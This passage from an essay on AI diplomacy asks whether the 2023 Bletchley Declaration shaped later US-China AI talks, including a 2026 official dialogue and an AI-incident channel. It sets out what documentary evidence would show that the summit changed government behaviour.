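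The two governments nevertheless returned to direct talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that, after Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. That September, after the leaders met again, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could let one government quickly warn the other when a system gets out of control, which the Declaration never provided for. The Trump administration had repudiated much of the Bletchley agenda, however, so it is harder to argue that the channel came directly from the summit.

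The most useful evidence of whether the signature mattered would be American and Chinese government papers from the preparations for the Woodside meeting. If officials proposed AI talks only after 1 November and cited the Declaration as common ground, Sunak could fairly claim to have helped bring the two governments together. If AI was already on the draft agenda in early October, Bletchley probably contributed little more than a friendly atmosphere.

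It would be even better evidence if a government had done something because of what it signed. For example, Beijing could have required its developers to test for loss of control and cited the Declaration or Bengio's report as a reason, or American officials could have shared a safety finding with China that they would otherwise have withheld. Praise for the summit from London or Beijing cannot show that signing changed what a government did.
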